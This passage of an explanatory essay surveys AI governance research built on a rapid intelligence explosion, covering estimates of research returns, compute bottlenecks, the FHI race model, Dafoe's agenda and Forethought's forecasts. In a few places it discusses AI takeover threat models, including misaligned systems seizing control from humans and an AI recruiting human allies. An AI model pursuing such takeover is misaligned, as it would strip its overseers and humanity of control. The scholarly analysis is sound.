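# Governance research agendas built on a rapid intelligence explosion

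## What an intelligence explosion is and how it can shape a research agenda

AI governance is the study of how companies, states and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems that already exist, but one branch starts from a forecast that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers. Research would then speed up enormously, and institutions would have only months to make decisions that normally take them years. Researchers in this branch ask who should control such a technology, how to keep a small group from seizing power with it, and whether anyone should build it at all.

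Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and it is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate, so a person can expect AGI in twenty years and a takeoff of weeks, or AGI next year and a slow takeoff. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less.

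### Good's argument and the three feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

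The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs defending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence. Most of the modern debate is about these two conditions.

Good wrote of machine design as a single activity. AI development involves several kinds of work, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops within it:

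- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting better chips make AI more capable.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, which turn out more chips.

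The loops differ in how long one cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and yield a useful stock of chips, and building a new factory takes years. The software loop is also the most likely to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists pass down to apprentices, and chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been slow.

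The software loop is the fastest but also the least certain to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. They also estimate that software improvements alone could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, equivalent to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These estimates are rough judgments informed by data.

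### Returns to research effort

In the software loop, better AI supplies more research effort, but each further improvement also takes more effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it needs 18, the two researchers take three months, their four successors take four and a half, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish it in six weeks, and progress speeds up. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

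The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in performance or efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software performance therefore grows as cumulative effort raised to the power r. Doubling performance requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But once AI does the research, effort per month grows in proportion to software performance, so each doubling of performance also doubles the effort available per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

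| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 3.4 months |

Progress accelerates only when r exceeds 1, which makes the exponent negative. The doubling times then shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. At r = 1.2 the sum is a little over nine months, and the formula gives infinite progress at that time. Real software would hit physical limits first, and r would fall as the software approached them.

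*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r: 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The values in the table, apart from 1, are close to these. Estimates of r can easily be off by a few tenths, which is enough to change whether the loop speeds up or dies down.

Software progress can still surge when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, after which progress would slow. They compare this, very roughly, to the yearly pace of leading AI systems in 2025, which included gains from better and more numerous chips. They do not find the eventual slowdown especially reassuring, because the surge would come when AI was already as good as the best human researchers.

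Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson infer r from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. To estimate software improvement, they collect studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. It halved every 9 or 16 months in image recognition, depending on the study, and about every 8 months in language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that. They settle on a halving time of about six months. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

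The results vary by field, from about 0.8 for chess to 1.4 for vision, and Eth and Davidson put the overall range for r at roughly 1 to 4. But human researchers had more chips every year, so to allow for a fixed stock of hardware, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, with the threshold in the middle.

The inputs to such estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and have estimated r themselves. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they note that a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are used in language models. The estimates also rely on a growth model that economists built for a very different setting, whole economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. The model puts no limit on how much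 research can run in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts near-infinite progress in five minutes.

### The objection from scarce computing power

AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments, so progress slows however clever the researchers are.

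Epoch AI gave this objection an economist's form, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out before disputing it. Let Y be the pace of software progress, K computing power and L cognitive labour, with today's values all equal to 1:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can contribute. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Y never exceeds 2^(−1/ρ). One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4 for labour and physical capital. If the same value applied to AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between roughly 2 and 100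 times today's pace.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, gives many replies. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Research needs experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them at a given level of capability.

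A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply because it draws on the history of AI rather than on evidence from manufacturing. But the largest runs grew throughout that decade, and their growth may have produced much of the improvement.

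The evidence for this suspicion comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If most gains work that way, a few old inventions combined with ever-larger runs could look like a steady stream of new ideas, and the gains would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The experiments were tiny compared with leading models, and Epoch AI warns against relying on a single paper. Still, they bear on the central question, which Josephson describes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* as whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

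Direct measurement has not settled whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of how far labour can replace computing power in frontier AI research, but the result depends on the model used, and the data don't establish which model is right. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead. In a second model, which allows for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, they are strong complements, so cleverer researchers alone may achieve little.

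Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which extra labour always helps but with a penalty for fixed computing power. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. If so, r falls to a third of its value, and all their estimates drop below 1. Another correction would raise r. Some published values assume that software efficiency triples each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is nearer tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, going from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles it.

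Training time is another obstacle, because each new model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs. Davidson thinks computing power would probably become a bottleneck only after several orders of magnitude of progress. Although he defends the idea of a software explosion, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training grows 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

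The newest estimates, from autumn 2026, use current data on AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in AI capability raise research productivity. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate so far is 9%, based on engineers at the AI company Anthropic who reported working four times as fast with AI after models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

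Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, splits r into two parts. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A software explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because if only efficiency improves, human researchers remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli declines to call this a probability. The calculation includes the chips that run the automated researchers but not those needed for experiments and training. It therefore does not address the objection that scarce computing power would prevent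 an explosion, and to the extent that this objection holds, 49% is too high.

A software explosion is thus a real possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely. This justifies some preparation, since Eth and Davidson warn that it may be too late to act by the time clear signs appear. An agenda whose proposals would help only if the explosion happens needs a stronger case.

### From premises to research questions

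Agendas in this field rarely assume only that an intelligence explosion will happen. They also assume some combination of five other premises, and that combination strongly influences which questions they cover.

Short timelines favour questions that existing institutions can act on within a few years. A fast takeoff makes it more important to set rules and plans in advance, because legislatures and courts will not keep up. If alignment is hard, the main danger is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans, and the natural question is how to delay or stop development. If alignment is tractable, the focus shifts to who controls AI, since it will do what somebody wants. Having only a few leading projects makes oversight simpler, because there are few companies to watch, but it also makes concentrated power more worrying. Early state involvement adds secrecy, military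 rivalry and treaties to the agenda, along with the problem of verification, since rival governments cannot easily observe each other's software progress.

A worked case shows how a premise becomes a question. Take two AI projects, one three months behind the other. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good, and the follower can live with that. Now let the leader automate its research, with a first doubling of one month and r at 1.9. Five doublings fit into the next three months, so by the time the follower reaches the same starting point the leader is 32 times ahead, and the gap is widening. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could open into large differences in power. At the extreme the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a single actor to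 dominate all others. (It would count for less if AI spread only slowly into actual use.)

In the first case, who runs the leading project matters mainly to its shareholders and customers. In the second, it may be a constitutional question that includes who can give the AI orders, who can overrule those orders, and what happens if a government takes over the project. Which actors to study then depends on the type of explosion. After a software explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, to hold power. If progress also needs better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence, and if it needs many more factories, China and the Gulf states may matter much more.

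## Early superintelligence governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The idea that a lead of a few months could become lasting dominance is older than the attempts to measure r. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005, worked out many of the idea's political consequences in the 2010s. They had little data on AI progress, so they relied on philosophical argument, simple game theory and historical analogy.

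### Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom derived the political problem from the speed of takeoff. He modelled an AI system's rate of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). At first humans supply most of the effort. After a "crossover" point the AI supplies most of it, which sets off the feedback loop that Good described. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though a slow one was possible. Katja Grace, who led the group, did not think the argument held. Later estimates of r also count against falling recalcitrance, because they imply that improvements become harder to find.

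The political outcome depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought that a project even a few months ahead in a fast takeoff could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. It could then suppress its rivals and establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

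If one project is going to dominate, the main questions are who runs it and whether outsiders can detect it in time, but if several are close together, each may sacrifice safety to win. *Superintelligence 28*, a later post from the reading group, lists what Bostrom hoped collaboration would bring, including more safety work, slower progress, less damage from conflict and fairer outcomes. Bostrom later judged that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code and scientific results could make the race so close that no project could accept a delay for safety and still win. *Superintelligence* also proposes a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity".

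Critics doubted that one project could get so far ahead. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants considered a rough calculation that a billion-dollar project would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant objected that the project could steal resources, or overpower armies without outproducing whole economies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump. Grace noted that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world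 is improving at a similar pace.

The participants also argued over the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Sceptics pointed to epidemics and to the many local people who joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a prominent AI forecaster, answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that domination does not require a sudden jump. When technology advances faster everywhere, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. This point weakens Christiano's objection but doesn't remove it, because the leader must still keep its advances from spreading to its rivals.

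### The race model

FHI had already produced a formal model of the race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

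A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The two balance at

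s = µ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams gamble more. If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up must go below the leader's safety level by more than Δ. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader settles there. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

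| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of information. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or know everyone's, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the conditions. With two teams, enmity (e) of 0.5 and importance of skill (µ) of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each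 knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods that give reckless teams less of an advantage. They suggest secrecy about capabilities in some conditions, but note that it can undermine the trust that agreements need. Their model does not include agreements, so it does not show whether inspections would do more good by helping to enforce an agreement than harm by revealing rivals' progress.

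The model also cannot be used to estimate how dangerous any actual race is, since nobody has measured µ or e for AI companies. Its percentages depend on the assumptions that every team faces the same enmity, knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and competes once for a single prize, with no warning accidents. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications but reply that a simple model is enough for useful insights. Readers in the online discussion *AI arms race* questioned the basic trade-off between safety and performance, because some safety work makes a system perform better, and proposed adding a government regulator. The first objection is more damaging, because a team that skimps on safety also falls behind when safety work improves performance. The model is best read as an account of incentives when precautions slow a team down.

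### The vector field approach

A race can be bad for everyone in it, but people disagree about what they want instead. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) looked for advice that people with different politics could all use. They assume without argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask how its special circumstances should change the emphasis that anyone gives to a policy goal. For example, those circumstances may call for a person to give economic equality more or less emphasis than they do now. The approach works like a vector field in mathematics, which attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show which way each should move.

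Generosity is one example. For 5% of world output to give every person $40,000 a year, output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 level, or about six doublings. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that human-level machine intelligence could bring a doubling every year or even every month. In such an economy, a donor who cares only slightly about strangers could end poverty at trivial cost, so it matters most that everyone with great wealth gives at least a little, which Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity".

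Other policy considerations follow from risk and speed. Superintelligence would endanger people who never agreed to its development, so fairness requires that they share in the benefits. Events could move faster than treaty negotiations, which makes it more valuable to be able to decide quickly or slow development down. If a system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, consent would be a poor safeguard, and people might need their own AI advisers before a deal counted as voluntary. The full list has twelve entries, including the treatment of digital minds, which few policymakers considered at the time.

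The policy desiderata that Bostrom and colleagues list can conflict, and their method has no rule for combining them. They want fast progress as well as caution. They warn that a decisive strategic advantage could concentrate power in whoever builds superintelligence first, yet they also suggest that it may be worth giving some actor such an advantage if nothing else can prevent a catastrophe. The ability to change a constitution quickly may help a government cope with an emergency, but it may also help a leader who wants to abolish elections. In a commentary, *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader complained that it was unclear what the list was for and what share of the important considerations it covered. Bostrom and colleagues say that the list is incomplete and is meant to help assess concrete proposals, which will differ from one actor to another. That answers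 the complaint about purpose, but the list gives little help with the hardest choices, which are between its own entries.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the institute's AI governance group, turned these concerns into a research programme that other scholars could join. His *AI Governance* (2018) divides the field into three clusters. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covers the contending parties, from domestic publics to rival states. "AI ideal governance" covers the arrangements that everyone would build if they could cooperate.

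The agenda opens with a scenario in which a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman capabilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe also includes any other AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, so the agenda does not depend entirely on superintelligence. Of the four catastrophic risks he lists, only misaligned AI requires broadly superhuman systems. Narrower systems could lead to totalitarian surveillance, great-power war, and competition that forces people to give up what they value.

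Dafoe explicitly identifies the research that each premise would make less useful. If progress is sudden and broad, studying the order in which capabilities will arrive is of little use, since most would come "at the same explosive moment". If AGI is less than ten years away, work on inequality, job losses and public opinion matters less. If AI gives states a strategic military benefit, international economics matters less because security dominates. A rapid intelligence explosion would thus narrow the agenda mainly to safety, state control, races and the institutions that might prevent those races.

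Dafoe asks how much safety would cost as a share of development costs. Ordinary incentives may be enough if the share is 1–10%, but a careful project can hardly compete with a careless one if it is more than 100%. Some safety problems might also be manageable with two years of work on a finished system but almost impossible without that time, which a race could eliminate. Dafoe does not assume that close races are always the most dangerous, and cites an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

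The agenda describes four kinds of international body that could help avoid a race. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does, and a third could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious would run AI development as a global monopoly, on the model of the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear technology in 1946. Dafoe thought AI was in several ways less suited to cooperation than other fields, because compliance is hard to define and check and cheating could quickly bring an advantage. He saw hope in relations between China and the West, which he called cooperative compared with those in other arms races. That hope now looks dated, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

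The programme included critics of fast takeoff. Dafoe cites Hanson, Christiano and Grace, among others, and notes that AI progress has tended to be gradual, uneven and spread across many places. The agenda is broad partly in response to this disagreement, and much of it would still be useful if the critics were right. The drawback of this breadth is that the agenda sets no priorities. Dafoe defends this as deliberate and advises researchers to specialise according to their skills and interests. That advice is reasonable for a young academic field with decades ahead of it, but much less so for the laboratory in his opening scenario.

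### What became of the programme

Dafoe's group left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. In a submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, the university had cited *Superintelligence* and the vector field paper as work that had influence outside academia.

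*Advanced AI governance*, a broad literature review of the field that grew out of the programme, divides research differently, into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and by what means, and work that proposes policies. Most of Dafoe's technical and political questions reappear there. Ideal governance, which Dafoe called the least developed cluster, no longer has a division of its own, and ethics and political theory are one source of lessons among several. The policy proposals are more concrete and include licences for developers, rules on the inputs to AI and pauses in development. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *AI Governance*, continued to argue for a broad field.

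Agendas that expect an intelligence explosion have kept more of Bostrom's analysis. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and argues that democracies must secure it first. Critics of race rhetoric reject that conclusion. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, starts from a similar premise but proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought has taken up the vector field paper's concerns about digital minds and concentrated power as part of a longer list of challenges.

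## Forethought's case that solving alignment is not enough

Forethought's list of challenges is part of its founding argument. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started the organisation in mid-2024, modelled it partly on the Future of Humanity Institute, and launched it publicly in March 2025. According to the launch announcement, *Forethought* (2025), they thought that the most likely time for AI research to become mostly automated was two to eight years away, and that many problems other than alignment were particularly neglected.

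*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. It also argues that people should start preparing now for many of the resulting problems, even if they expect alignment to succeed. The second claim depends on the first, because institutions could deal with most of these problems as they came up if progress continued at its usual pace.

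### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 arrive by 1935. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would turn out the same if people sped up too, but human thought, elections and treaty talks would keep their usual pace. The period would therefore resemble the real twentieth century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

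To argue that this could happen, they estimate the growth of "AI research effort", which they measure by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely. In early 2025 the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, for a combined gain of more than tenfold. Running a model was also getting about ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies could therefore run about 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

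MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. They get 600 by dividing AI's yearly growth rate (2,400%) by the human rate (4%). Measured by doubling time, the gap is smaller but still very large. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80.

They then project these trends over ten years in two scenarios:

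| | Growth per year in early 2025 | Moderate scenario, ten-year total | Rapid scenario, ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 10^3 | 10^9 |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5× | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 10^11 (about 12× a year) | 10^17 (about 50× a year) |
| Human researchers | 1.04× | 1.5 | 1.5 |

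In the moderate scenario, training runs grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the electricity supply, and algorithms keep improving in proportion. In the rapid scenario, AI also improves its own software, and algorithms become a billion times more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the rapid total as 10^17 in their table but 10^16 in their text. The text appears to be wrong, because it multiplies a ten-million-fold gain in effective training compute by a further million and gives 10^12 instead of 10^13. The difference changes the yearly rate from 50-fold to 40-fold, which doesn't affect the argument.

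To find out how much research effort a century in a decade would take, they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With research effort growing 4% a year, technology then grows steadily at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

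Progress at ten times that rate requires research effort to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then grow 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a deliberately cautious forecast for the ten years after AI matches human researchers. In that forecast, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or 10^7-fold over the decade. Under the model, that produces more than 300 years of progress. (They later describe their low forecast as a ten-billion-fold increase, which is a thousand times more than their table supports.) The argument can therefore hold even if r, the returns to research effort in AI software, is below 1. It still requires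 AI that can do almost all the thinking involved in research, which they expect within two decades and possibly within one.

### Do more copies mean more research?

The estimate of 25-fold yearly growth assumes that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a result from a simple board game that is slightly more favourable than this assumption, and one from language models that implies halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Using the language-model result, the moderate scenario yields growth by a factor of about 10^7.5 over the decade, or 5.6-fold a year. This is much less than 25-fold, but still far more than their model requires.

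Counting copies could also understate the gain, because companies can use better training to make AI smarter instead of cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, and that in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of opponents who voted on each move with advice from strong players. More recently, James Tillman observed in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, November 2026) that some models now keep improving when they get far more computing power for one problem than they had for any problem in training. A company could then put enormous resources into a single important question, such as how to make AI algorithms more efficient.

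So far, however, the growth in AI labour has sped up research much less than the growth in copies might suggest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding. The evidence behind it ranges from a speed-up of 1.04–1.2 times, in a study by the evaluation organisation METR, to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR thinks its own figures are too low. One private estimate puts the gain in AI research labour at 1.7 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast starts only when AI can replace researchers, so these figures don't refute it, but they show how little extra copies contribute while humans must still do part of the job. The last parts may also be the most expensive to automate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task costs more to solve as scaling becomes more expensive.

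### Can experiments and institutions keep pace?

Research also needs laboratories, instruments and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that average progress matters more than progress in the slowest field, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply much of the century's worth of progress. Where experiments are scarce, AI could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and analysing the best ones, and simulations could replace some of them.

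Forethought also adjusts the model by giving thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs a weight of 30%. If physical inputs stay fixed, the formula implies that cognitive effort must rise about 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. Forethought rounds this up to 10,000-fold. Its cautious forecast is a 10^7-fold rise, which is a thousand times larger.

The adjustment is less cautious than it looks, because its formula lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking were as hard to substitute for equipment as labour is for capital in American manufacturing (a ρ of −0.4), unlimited thinking could raise total research effort only about twentyfold, with equipment and physical labour still weighted at 30%. A 620-fold increase would also require at least thirty times as much laboratory equipment and physical labour.

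Building that much in ten years would depend on robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots. In one of their examples, a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 and pays for itself in under six months. If the stock of robots doubled every six months, it would grow thirtyfold in two and a half years, although wages and the return on each robot would fall as robots multiplied. In their other example, automated factories double every two and a half years, so thirtyfold growth takes about twelve years. The prediction of a century's progress in a decade is therefore much less secure than a thousandfold margin suggests.

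MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a note, which credits the economist Phil Trammell. If most research steps must happen one after another, progress may rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A 10^7-fold increase in effort would then make technology grow about 13 times as fast as now. They say the case then "no longer seems clear", especially since their calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Technology would also reach that speed only at the end of the decade. If research effort grows at a constant rate, the average speed over the decade is about seven times today's, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. Governments would still find that very hard to manage, so the case for preparation doesn't depend on a full century of progress.

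Slow institutions are late to respond to new technologies, but they can also delay those technologies. As an example of how badly institutions would cope with faster change, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an American advisory committee that met to consider a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps because the regulator must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. But the committee also delayed the vaccine, and a regulator that holds back a technology gives everyone more time to adapt to it. They reply that a country could waive its permit requirements and outgrow the others. The danger is therefore greatest for technologies that a government or company can use without anyone else's permission, such as weapons and its own software.

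### The "all or nothing" view and the grand challenges

Many people who expect superintelligence believe that only alignment matters. They think that if alignment fails, humanity will permanently lose power to AI and no other preparation will help, and that if it succeeds, people can ask superintelligence to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view. It implies deferral, which means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to solve.

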